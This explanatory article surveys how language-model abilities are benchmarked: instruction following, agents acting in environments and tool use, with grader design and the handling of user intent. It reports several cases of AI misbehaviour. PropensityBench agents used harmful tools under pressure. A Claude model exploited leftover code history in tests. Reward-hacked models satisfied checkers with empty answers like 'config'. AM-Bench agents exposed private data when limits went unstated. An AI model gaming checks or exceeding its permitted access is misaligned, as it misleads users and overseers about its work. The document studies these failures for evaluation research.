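# Evaluating advanced language model abilities: following human intent, acting in external environments and using tools

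## Three abilities and what a test score claims

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, which it learns to do by training on very large collections of writing. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Early benchmarks mostly posed questions with known answers. Developers now also have models do work for people, such as changing a booking or repairing a program, and question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to how well models will do that work. Evaluators have therefore tried to measure three further abilities: following people's intent, acting in an environment that changes in response, and using tools.

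### The survey's grouping

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classes all three as "advanced" abilities, and a March 2026 revision keeps the scheme. Its "basic" abilities are generating language, using knowledge and reasoning, and testers can check most of these with well-defined problems.

They used "human alignment" to mean that a model conforms to human values and needs, and they divided this into criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Their tests were mostly sets of written questions and sentences, including TruthfulQA for truthfulness and two collections for social bias, but they considered human judgement a more direct method.

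Interaction with the external environment meant receiving feedback from an outside system and acting on it. A model that repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results is an agent. The environment is the system it acts on, whose state its actions can change. In their own experiments, Zhao and colleagues used two simulations, a household described in text (ALFWorld) and a mock online shop (WebShop).

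Tool manipulation meant using an outside program, such as a search engine or a calculator, when a problem called for one. The model does this through a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Evaluators mostly tested this ability indirectly, by setting hard reasoning problems and taking right answers as evidence of good tool use. The survey lists GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems, as a test of both reasoning and calculator use, but a model that did the sums without a calculator could score just as well. Zhao and colleagues themselves used HotpotQA, which involves a search engine, and Gorilla, which involves calls to other models.

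Using tools and acting in external environments are overlapping abilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main bridge between a model's reasoning and its actions in the world. A calculator doesn't change the environment, but a tool that updates a database does, so a benchmark built around tools of the second kind tests both abilities.

The survey's scores for ALFWorld and WebShop come from models of 2022 and 2023. The table lists two of these scores alongside later figures from *Depth Before Breadth*, in which Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on tasks from the same two environments.

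| Model | Preparation | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Worked examples in the prompt | 58.96% | 15.60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 2 | Worked examples in the prompt | 77.61% | 19.20% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting only | 60.3% | 35.9% | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Prompting only | 14.8% | 7.8% | Du and colleagues |
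| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Training in the environment | 96.1% | 82.6% | Du and colleagues |

These tests no longer show what the most capable models can do. A small model trained in the right environment scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable general system from 2025, so a high score now reflects that training more than a general ability to act in environments. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores lower than Claude 2 on ALFWorld, although it is about two years newer. This is more likely due to a difference in set-up than in ability, since Zhao and colleagues put two worked examples of the household tasks in each prompt.

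Even within one set-up, the ranking of models can depend on how success is measured. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that WebShop's success rate counts only purchases that match every attribute in the instruction, while its task score gives credit for partial matches. Claude 2 had a higher success rate than ChatGPT but a lower task score (34.96 against 45.12).

### From request to verdict

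An evaluation of an agent has several parts. Suppose evaluators want to test an assistant for a dental clinic. The task consists of a request and a criterion for success. In the request, a patient asks to move Thursday's check-up to next week, on any day but Monday. The starting state is a copy of the clinic's appointment database, which contains her one booking and two free slots next week, one on Monday and one on Wednesday.

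The harness, which some developers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its context and tools and runs its loop. It passes the model the request, the clinic's rules and a description of two tools, one that lists free slots and one that moves a booking. The model calls the first tool, and the harness runs the function and returns the two slots. The model then calls the second tool with the Wednesday slot, and the database changes. Finally, the model tells the patient that her check-up is now on Wednesday. The messages, tool calls, results and changes of state together make up the trajectory.

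The grader then checks that the database contains exactly one booking in the patient's name, on the Wednesday, and that every other patient's booking is unchanged. Both conditions hold, so it records a pass. The score is the share of attempts that pass across all the tasks in the benchmark. Each task is often attempted several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

Checking the database matters because the agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists. In the clinic example, a grader that read only the last message would pass an attempt in which the second tool call had failed. To pass, the model has to respect the patient's wish about Monday, fill in the tool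 calls correctly and leave the database in the right state, and a single "fail" does not show which of these went wrong. The harness also affects the result. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who work on a harness and see a composite benchmark score move by a few percentage points without knowing why.

The grader in the clinic is a program. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, and they suit any condition a developer can state exactly. They are also brittle. Anthropic reports that one grader penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

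Human graders can judge things the program cannot, such as whether the message to the patient was clear and polite. They either mark one answer at a time or choose the better of two. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the standard for calibrating other graders, but such judgement is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues add that graders differ in taste and level of education, and that others can seldom reproduce the results.

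The third kind of grader is an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or a trajectory, often using a rubric (a list of written criteria). LLM judges can grade far more free text than people can, but their verdicts can change between runs. Zhao and colleagues also report that judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output. For the TruthfulQA scores in their survey's own table, they followed earlier work in using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the judge in place of people. That model was also one of those being tested, and it finished behind ChatGPT and both Claude models.

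### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. A propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and extra capability can only raise it. With a propensity, both too little and too much can spoil the result, so the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

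P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. As u goes to infinity, the upper limit disappears and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

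Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, in graded steps, on four traits, including risk aversion. For most pairs of model and trait, the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the instructed level. A propensity score therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a few sentences can shift it. It is less clear how much propensities matter for ordinary tests. Adding them to capabilities improved predictions of success on benchmarks not used to train the predictor by a small but statistically significant 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when agents carry out long tasks.

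*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of that kind. The researchers gave agents a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions described both as able to complete the task but explicitly warned against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while twelve messages raised the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer. When asked about the harmful tools, the models called them unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, but they had used one in 46.9% of scenarios by the time the pressure reached its highest level. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocuous names and left the warnings in place.

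The experiment shows that a model can classify an action correctly and still take it. A test of classification alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The 46.9% does not estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use, because the safe route never worked and a single use of the harmful tool at any stage counted against the model.

Zhao and colleagues call human alignment "a key ability", which is only partly right. Working out what somebody wants from a long, untidy request does take skill. But a low score on an alignment test may mean that the model misunderstood the request, or that it understood and did something else, and these faults need different remedies. More caution is not always better either, since a model that is too cautious refuses harmless requests. The survey's results also make it hard to treat alignment as a single ability. Among the openly available models, LLaMA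 2-Chat did best on TruthfulQA and Vicuna 13B on one of the bias tests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the tests' different purposes. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI separates abilities from tendencies more firmly. According to the law firm BCLP, it lists offensive cyber skills among a model's capabilities and "misalignment with human intent" among its propensities.

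### Four premises

In the clinic example, the score is the share of attempts that ended with the right entry in the database. The claim that a model can manage appointments goes beyond this score and needs further support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and assumptions A together yield the inference I. The idea comes from psychological testing, where, on one influential account, validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. Even the most modest inference, from the test items to unseen items of the same kind, ordinarily assumes that the items are independent of the model's training, that they are a random sample and that there are enough of them.

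Bolder inferences from a test score need more support. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a score of 82% on an agent benchmark does not mean the agent has 82% of the intended capability. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that each link in a chain of inferences needs its own support. For instance, a developer's score on questions about supplied texts and a law or consulting firm's own study of reviewed memos may both be sound without either supporting the other.

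A high score shows that a model really has one of the three abilities only if four premises hold. These cases show that each premise can fail. The first three cases and the last come from Anthropic's guide.

1. The grader's verdicts are right. The evaluation group METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it.
2. Passes come from doing the task. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier attempts.
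3. The result is repeatable and belongs to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on the benchmark CORE-Bench after researchers repaired faults in the test and ran the same model in a less restrictive harness.
4. The tasks stand for the ability as people use it. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5, because its short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

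The leftover code history raised scores, while the faults in METR's tasks and in CORE-Bench lowered them. Evaluators therefore also need to check a low score before concluding that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

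## Following stated instructions

Instruction following is the ability to satisfy the constraints stated in a request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) divides a request into a task, such as writing a recipe, and one or more constraints on the output, such as a word limit. Instruction following is the narrowest form of human alignment, since evaluators compare the answer only with what the user wrote. Incomplete or ambiguous requests also require the model to work out what the user meant.

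A short program can check some constraints, for example by counting the words in an answer or looking for a keyword. Semantic constraints, such as a sympathetic tone or suitability for ten-year-olds, concern what the text says or how it comes across. Evaluators have a person or an LLM judge check these.

### Constraints a program can check

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known test of whether models follow constraints that a program can check. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from 25 types, and a short Python function checks each type. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only two billion parameters, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

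Pyatkin and colleagues argued that these IFEval scores overstated the models' skill, because developers had trained on the same 25 types of constraint. The technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, describes making training examples from IFEval's list of constraints. To test whether the skill carried over to other constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached these to 300 unreleased prompts from real users, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

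The drop may partly reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be hard. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Training a model on more of IFEval's constraint types raised its IFEval score but had much less effect on its IFBench score. Models also did worse when a familiar constraint came with unfamiliar numbers, such as limits of 1 to 20 sentences after training on limits of 20 to 40. This suggests that the models had not fully learned to follow sentence limits in general.

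Scores on IFBench have since risen. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 77.1% and GPT-5.5 had 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its composite index "due to saturation", saying it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. Grok 4.3 now leads the company's leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, barely above the earlier top score. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports scores for recent open-weight models, including 73.71% for its own model, 73.55% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 59.87% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

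Well-known models differed by almost 30 points on IFBench, so it does not seem saturated. The ranking is also surprising, since Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the composite index but scored below 60% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that laboratories train heavily for coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves instruction following. Another possible reason is that models differ in what they sacrifice when a constraint makes the task hard to do well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models prioritise the recipe, while models trained on the checkers' verdicts tend to prioritise the constraint. IFBench scores only the constraint, so a low score may partly reflect a tendency to put the task first.

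### Satisfying every constraint at once

Users generally expect an answer to satisfy all of their constraints, and many benchmarks therefore grade on an all-or-nothing rule. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, write the rule as a product. For a conversation x, a response r and k constraints,

pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × vₖ(x, r),

where each verdict v is 1 if the response satisfies that constraint and 0 if it does not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks for which the product is 1, and the constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the model satisfies.

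If constraints were independent, a model that satisfies each one 70% of the time would satisfy all three in a task about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and all six in a longer task about 12% of the time. The task score can therefore fall steeply as constraints are added, even though the model handles each constraint as well as before.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the all-or-nothing rule to requests that include semantic constraints. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged each criterion separately. GPT-5 scored highest of the late-2025 models tested, averaging 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of single complex requests, 73.9% of those with instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and 72.8% of those with instructions in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model.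 The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these percentages are for unusually hard requests.

The number of criteria explains a small part of the gap between GPT-5's scores on single requests and system prompts, and none of the gap between single requests and carried-over instructions. Single requests have about seven criteria on average, carried-over instructions six and system prompts ten. If the criteria were independent, GPT-5's scores would correspond to satisfying about 98% of the criteria for single requests, 95% for carried-over instructions and 97% for system prompts.

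Xu and colleagues designed the ComplexIF benchmark to vary the number of constraints and the length of the conversation separately. For program-graded tasks, a language model first strips an existing request of its formatting demands, leaving a bare task such as writing a poem about nature. The researchers then draw one to three constraints from IFBench's list. A model playing the user plans a conversation of four to ten user turns, and a model works the constraints into those turns in natural wording. A program discards the task if the rewording changed any number or quoted phrase. A strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) then plays the assistant and writes up to eight versions of the final answer. The researchers keep the task if at least one version satisfies every constraint. After balancing the set, they had 1,245 tasks.

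The tested models receive the earlier conversation and write only the last answer. In one task, the user's third message requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one, and the fourth asks for a final revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

The average pass rate on these tasks across 14 models was 25.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.4%. The table gives results for four of the models and their scores on a separate set of tasks that LLM judges graded.

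| Model | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints | All program-graded tasks | Judge-graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 64.5% |

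These figures are a poor comparison of open-weight and proprietary models because the proprietary models reasoned at length before answering, while almost all the open-weight ones, including both Qwen models in the table, ran with reasoning turned off. In a separate experiment, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's.

The average pass rate fell by more than half between one constraint and three, but the share of individual constraints satisfied stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. The pass rate fell because each added constraint gave the model another chance to fail, not because individual constraints became harder to satisfy. The drop was somewhat smaller than it would be if the constraints were independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 60.5% of the individual constraints in three-constraint tasks, which would give a pass rate of 22% under independence,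 but its actual rate was 31.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to failures clustering in tasks where every constraint is hard to satisfy.

In ComplexIF, conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models followed constraints from the opening message as reliably as later ones. This result may not extend to other settings. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested 11 models on multi-turn coding work, and for most of them the rate of full compliance fell to zero after six turns. One difference is that ComplexIF supplies prewritten earlier replies. In the poem task those replies followed the rules, so the model had examples to copy and no mistakes of its own to build on.

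### What the eight-try filter does

ComplexIF's filter is a form of pass@8, in which one success in eight attempts is enough. It guards against impossible tasks, where a low score could simply mean that some constraints contradicted each other or did not fit the topic.

A task can pass this filter even if the strong model usually fails it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). This helps explain how Claude Opus 4.6 could pass less than a third of a set it helped select. Of 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models had answered, 36% were passed by none of the 14.

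The filter also limits how hard the benchmark can be, because it removes any task that the strong model failed eight times, even if a better model could solve it. For 13 of the 14 models, the tasks kept with Opus 4.6 as the strong model were easier than those kept with GPT-5.4, by up to 12 points.

The filter probably makes additional constraints look easier to follow than they are. It removes most constraints that are hard to combine, and before the researchers rebalanced the set, about 65% of the tasks had only one constraint. The remaining three-constraint tasks are therefore likely to contain easier combinations than a random draw would. This may partly explain why the constraint-level rate held steady.

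### Semantic constraints and the choice of judge

For the judge-graded half of ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues modeled 1,471 new tasks on prompts from AdvancedIF, with a median of six criteria per task. Models satisfied 90.6% of the individual criteria, more than twice the rate for format constraints, but no model passed more than 76.5% of the tasks because missing a single criterion fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on this half and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on the format half, so neither half can replace the other.

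Three judges graded the same answers, and a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient, passing 68.1% of tasks on average, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest, passing 61.2%. That 6.9-point gap is much larger than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing scores from different judges could easily reverse the order of two models. However, the three judges ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

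Individual verdicts were less reliable than the rankings. Two judges agreed on about 93% to 95% of the criteria they graded, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, since answers met most criteria. Errors in individual verdicts largely average out over thousands of criteria, but they matter more to a developer who wants to know why a particular answer failed.

### When instructions conflict

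A developer's system prompt and a user's message sometimes conflict. No answer could then pass under the product rule, so evaluators must first decide which instruction takes priority and remove the other from the list. Xu and colleagues mention two related benchmarks from 2025. IHEval tests whether models put system instructions above a user's conflicting ones, and SysBench tests whether they keep following the system prompt over several turns.

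Models can also fail to follow a system instruction when nothing conflicts with it. In one ComplexIF task, the system prompt set up a social-media adviser called Pixel, whose knowledge of trends ended in early 2023, and told it to acknowledge this limit if asked about later events. The user asked what was popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its suggestions as the latest practice, although it could have admitted the gap and still offered general advice. It met the other five criteria, including those for a playful tone and emoji.

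Instructions can also conflict with a model's default behavior. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of frontier models as coding agents and separately scored the rules that went against what models do by default. All 12 followed those rules less often than rules in general, by an average of 5.81 points. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 85.9% on rules in general and 78.6% on those that went against defaults. Some passes on ordinary rules may therefore come from default behavior, since a model gets credit even if it would have done the same thing without the rule.

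### Passing the check and spoiling the answer

A program that checks only the constraint will pass an answer that ignores the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested for this by giving frontier models IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Three LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 10. All the models compared scored well on the plain requests, but their ratings fell when the constraints were added, most of all for the models with the highest IFBench scores. The judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one plain request 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the checker passed even though the judges rated it 2.00.

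The researchers' training experiments suggest that much of the loss of quality is avoidable, although some is not, as with the tiramisu recipe, and these ratings depend on LLM judges. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. When the reward was based on the checkers' results, the average IFBench score over five model set-ups rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one of these models answered only "config", which passed. This is reward hacking, meaning that the model satisfies a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Agents also do this on more elaborate tasks.

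Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The left side is the probability of the answer given the request and its constraints. The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer satisfies the constraints, and the second is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The checker's reward covers only the first factor. Rewarding the second factor directly did not work either, because repetitive text is highly predictable. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive answers, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

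The proposed solution, CALIF, compares each new answer with two that the model wrote before training, one with the constraints and one without. A new answer that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus if its probability, given the request alone, lies between the probabilities of those two answers. An answer more probable than the unconstrained one earns no bonus. CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.64%, a gain less than half as large as that from the checkers alone, and left quality slightly higher than before training, at 4.59.

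*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) scores content as well as formatting. In most of its tasks, a model drafts a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. Programs check the formatting, and an LLM judge checks whether each section covers what the prompt requires. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the outline tasks. On tasks without an outline, where every constraint applied to the whole document, it averaged 0.71 and no model exceeded 0.85. The scores give partial credit, so the 0.96 does not contradict the much lower figures from ComplexIF.

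Goldstein and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with two kinds of reward. Training on IFTrain, which Pyatkin and colleagues released alongside IFBench, raised the model's IFBench score by 16 points but lowered its AdvancedIF score by 1.8, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5. Training on LIFT's own tasks, which also reward content, avoided this sharp drop in length. It raised the LIFT score by 39.9 points, but the IFBench and AdvancedIF scores by less than one point each. Each kind of training mainly helped on the benchmark it resembled, much as training on IFEval's constraints had mainly helped on IFEval.

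## Acting on what the user meant

The model that answered "config" when asked to explain some code obeyed the stated limit on repeated words. Comparing an answer with the wording of a request cannot catch this failure, because the wording is only the user's attempt to convey their intent. A user's intent is the outcome they want and the limits they want it to stay within.

### Intent and instruction

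The wording of a request to the dental clinic's assistant can differ from what the patient wants. Suppose a patient writes that she is abroad until Friday and would like the first free slot, which is on Wednesday. An assistant that books Wednesday follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Her message says when she is away, so the assistant had enough information to choose a slot she could attend.

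Another patient writes on a Monday and asks for an appointment "next Friday", which could reasonably mean the Friday of that week or the one after. The assistant can't tell from the message which he meant. It can ask him, or it can book one date and tell him which it chose.

A third patient wants Wednesday at ten, when someone else already has an appointment. The assistant's tools would let it move that person, and nothing in the request rules this out. Any receptionist would know not to do it, so it is fair to expect the same of the assistant. It would be less fair to expect the assistant to guess a rule specific to this clinic, such as keeping Wednesday mornings for children.

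To test whether an agent acts on what the user meant, evaluators have to decide in advance what the user wants, withhold part of that from the agent, and decide which missing details it could reasonably fill in.

### Removing information from a task

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks of practical computer work, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, each of which either omits one kind of information or makes it ambiguous. The three kinds are the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the inputs, sources and operating details) and the constraints (which actions and data are permitted). In the full version of one task, the model must give the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous-goal version, it must give "a suitable summary" of the file,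 and in the missing-goal version, it gets the file's name but no instruction about what to do with it.

The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, which gives 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. In all seven conditions, the grader applied the full version's requirements. Success requires both completion and compliance. Completion means the agent produced the required output or final state and took the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the constraints, including any that the researchers had removed from its instructions.

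| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. Unclear context added the most tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), an average of 66,600 per run, perhaps because agents spent effort comparing possible sources.

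Agents finished slightly more tasks with the constraints missing than with full information, but every run they finished without the constraints broke a limit. A benchmark that measured only completion would have missed these violations. An unclear limit is probably more dangerous for users than an unclear goal, because it tends to produce finished work with a violation they may not notice, whereas an unclear goal tends to leave work visibly undone.

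Performance on complete instructions was also a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with full information but ranked fourth and last of the five models on the average of the incomplete versions. The ranking of the harnesses also changed.

### Limits the agents never saw

One objection to AM-Bench is that it fails agents for breaking rules nobody gave them. This can be serious, as in one of its scheduling tasks. The full version has a ban on opening protected profiles or validation packets, along with warnings in the tool descriptions that these contain private data and are not needed. The missing-constraint version omits both the ban and the warnings, and the user tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader still records a violation if the agent follows this suggestion and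 opens the packet.

The 4.7% compliance rate is therefore not evidence that agents are reckless. At least in this task, the hidden rule is more like the clinic's unwritten policy about Wednesday mornings than the obvious wrong of moving another patient. The ambiguous version is only a little fairer. It forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describes the packet as something used to complete the submission, so the agent has little reason to suspect that the packet contains such material.

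AM-Bench's results show how much agents depend on explicit limits. The researchers looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, on 33 tasks where both types of restricted tool were available in every condition. Out of 99 runs per condition, it exposed sensitive data in none with full information, 56 with ambiguous constraints and 98 with missing constraints. The agent could do the work without the restricted tools, and it avoided them when the instructions ruled them out. This is a good reason to state access limits when giving work to an agent, even when they seem obvious. AM-Bench's overall compliance rates do not show whether agents respect limits that any sensible person would infer.

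The same objection applies to the goals. When a request names a file but no task, an agent can only guess or ask, yet the grader still requires a line count, so the test's design causes part of the fall in completion.

### What a question is worth

Asking is often the right response to an unclear request, but AM-Bench's agents never received a reply. In one run, GLM-5.3 had to set up a shared directory without knowing which permissions the user wanted. It listed its tools, read the policy and wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." The grader marked the task incomplete, as it would have if the agent had given up.

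This makes the agents look worse than they are, but it does not explain most of the fall in completion. With the goal missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs and left the task incomplete in 86.2%. Even if every run with a question ended incomplete, those runs would make up only 37% of the incomplete runs. With an ambiguous goal, they would make up 18%.

Huang and colleagues estimated what the questions might have been worth by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked:

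estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the share of successes in the three full-information runs of the same task, model and harness. If the agent asked a question and two of those three runs succeeded, its run counts as two-thirds of a success. Runs without a question keep their original result.

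| Version of the task | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Letting agents ask questions raised success by only about three points when the constraints were ambiguous or missing, because agents hardly ever asked. In the few runs where constraints were missing and agents did ask, estimated success was 64.8%. An agent can usually tell that it has no goal, but it may see no sign that a constraint is missing.

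The estimate favors asking in several ways. It assumes that a single reply restores everything the researchers removed, even if the agent asked about only part of it, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also does not count any violation that came before the question. On the other hand, more agents might ask if they could expect an answer. The Codex harness, for one, ran in a non-interactive mode.

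A more direct method is to let the agent continue both ways. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, start from one point in a conversation and run several continuations in which the agent first asks a given question and gets an answer, and several in which it proceeds as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

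where h is the conversation so far, z is the thing to ask about, Q is the expected result after asking and V is the expected result of carrying on. The value can be zero even when the answer is informative. If both available flights belong to one airline, asking which airline a traveller prefers reveals something about the traveller but cannot help the agent choose. Asking about an arrival deadline might. The value also depends on the agent, since one that ignores the answer gains nothing from it. Unlike the AM-Bench estimate, this method captures answers that the agent misuses, but it needs an environment that can reply.

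### Scoring the decision to ask

How often an agent asks for clarification is a poor measure of its judgement about when to ask. If half the requests in a test are unclear, an agent that asks about all of those and none of the others has a rate of 50%. An agent that does the reverse has the same rate, and an agent that decides by coin toss will average 50% too.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, built tests of this kind from WebShop and ALFWorld, making half the tasks incomplete. He scored the agents on precision, the share of their questions that concerned incomplete tasks, and recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which they asked. The F1 score combines the two:

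F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 0.67. This agent would exasperate its users but still gets a respectable score, so other agents' scores need to be compared with 0.67. F1 also ignores the content of the question, so an agent that needed a shirt size could earn full credit by asking about the budget.

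Matsnev's own method separates two reasons for doubt. An agent shopping for a shirt may hesitate because many shirts fit the description or because the user never gave a size, but only the missing size is a reason to ask the user. He had agents report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request as separate numbers, and ask when the uncertainty reached a threshold. Averaged over five models, their F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence number.

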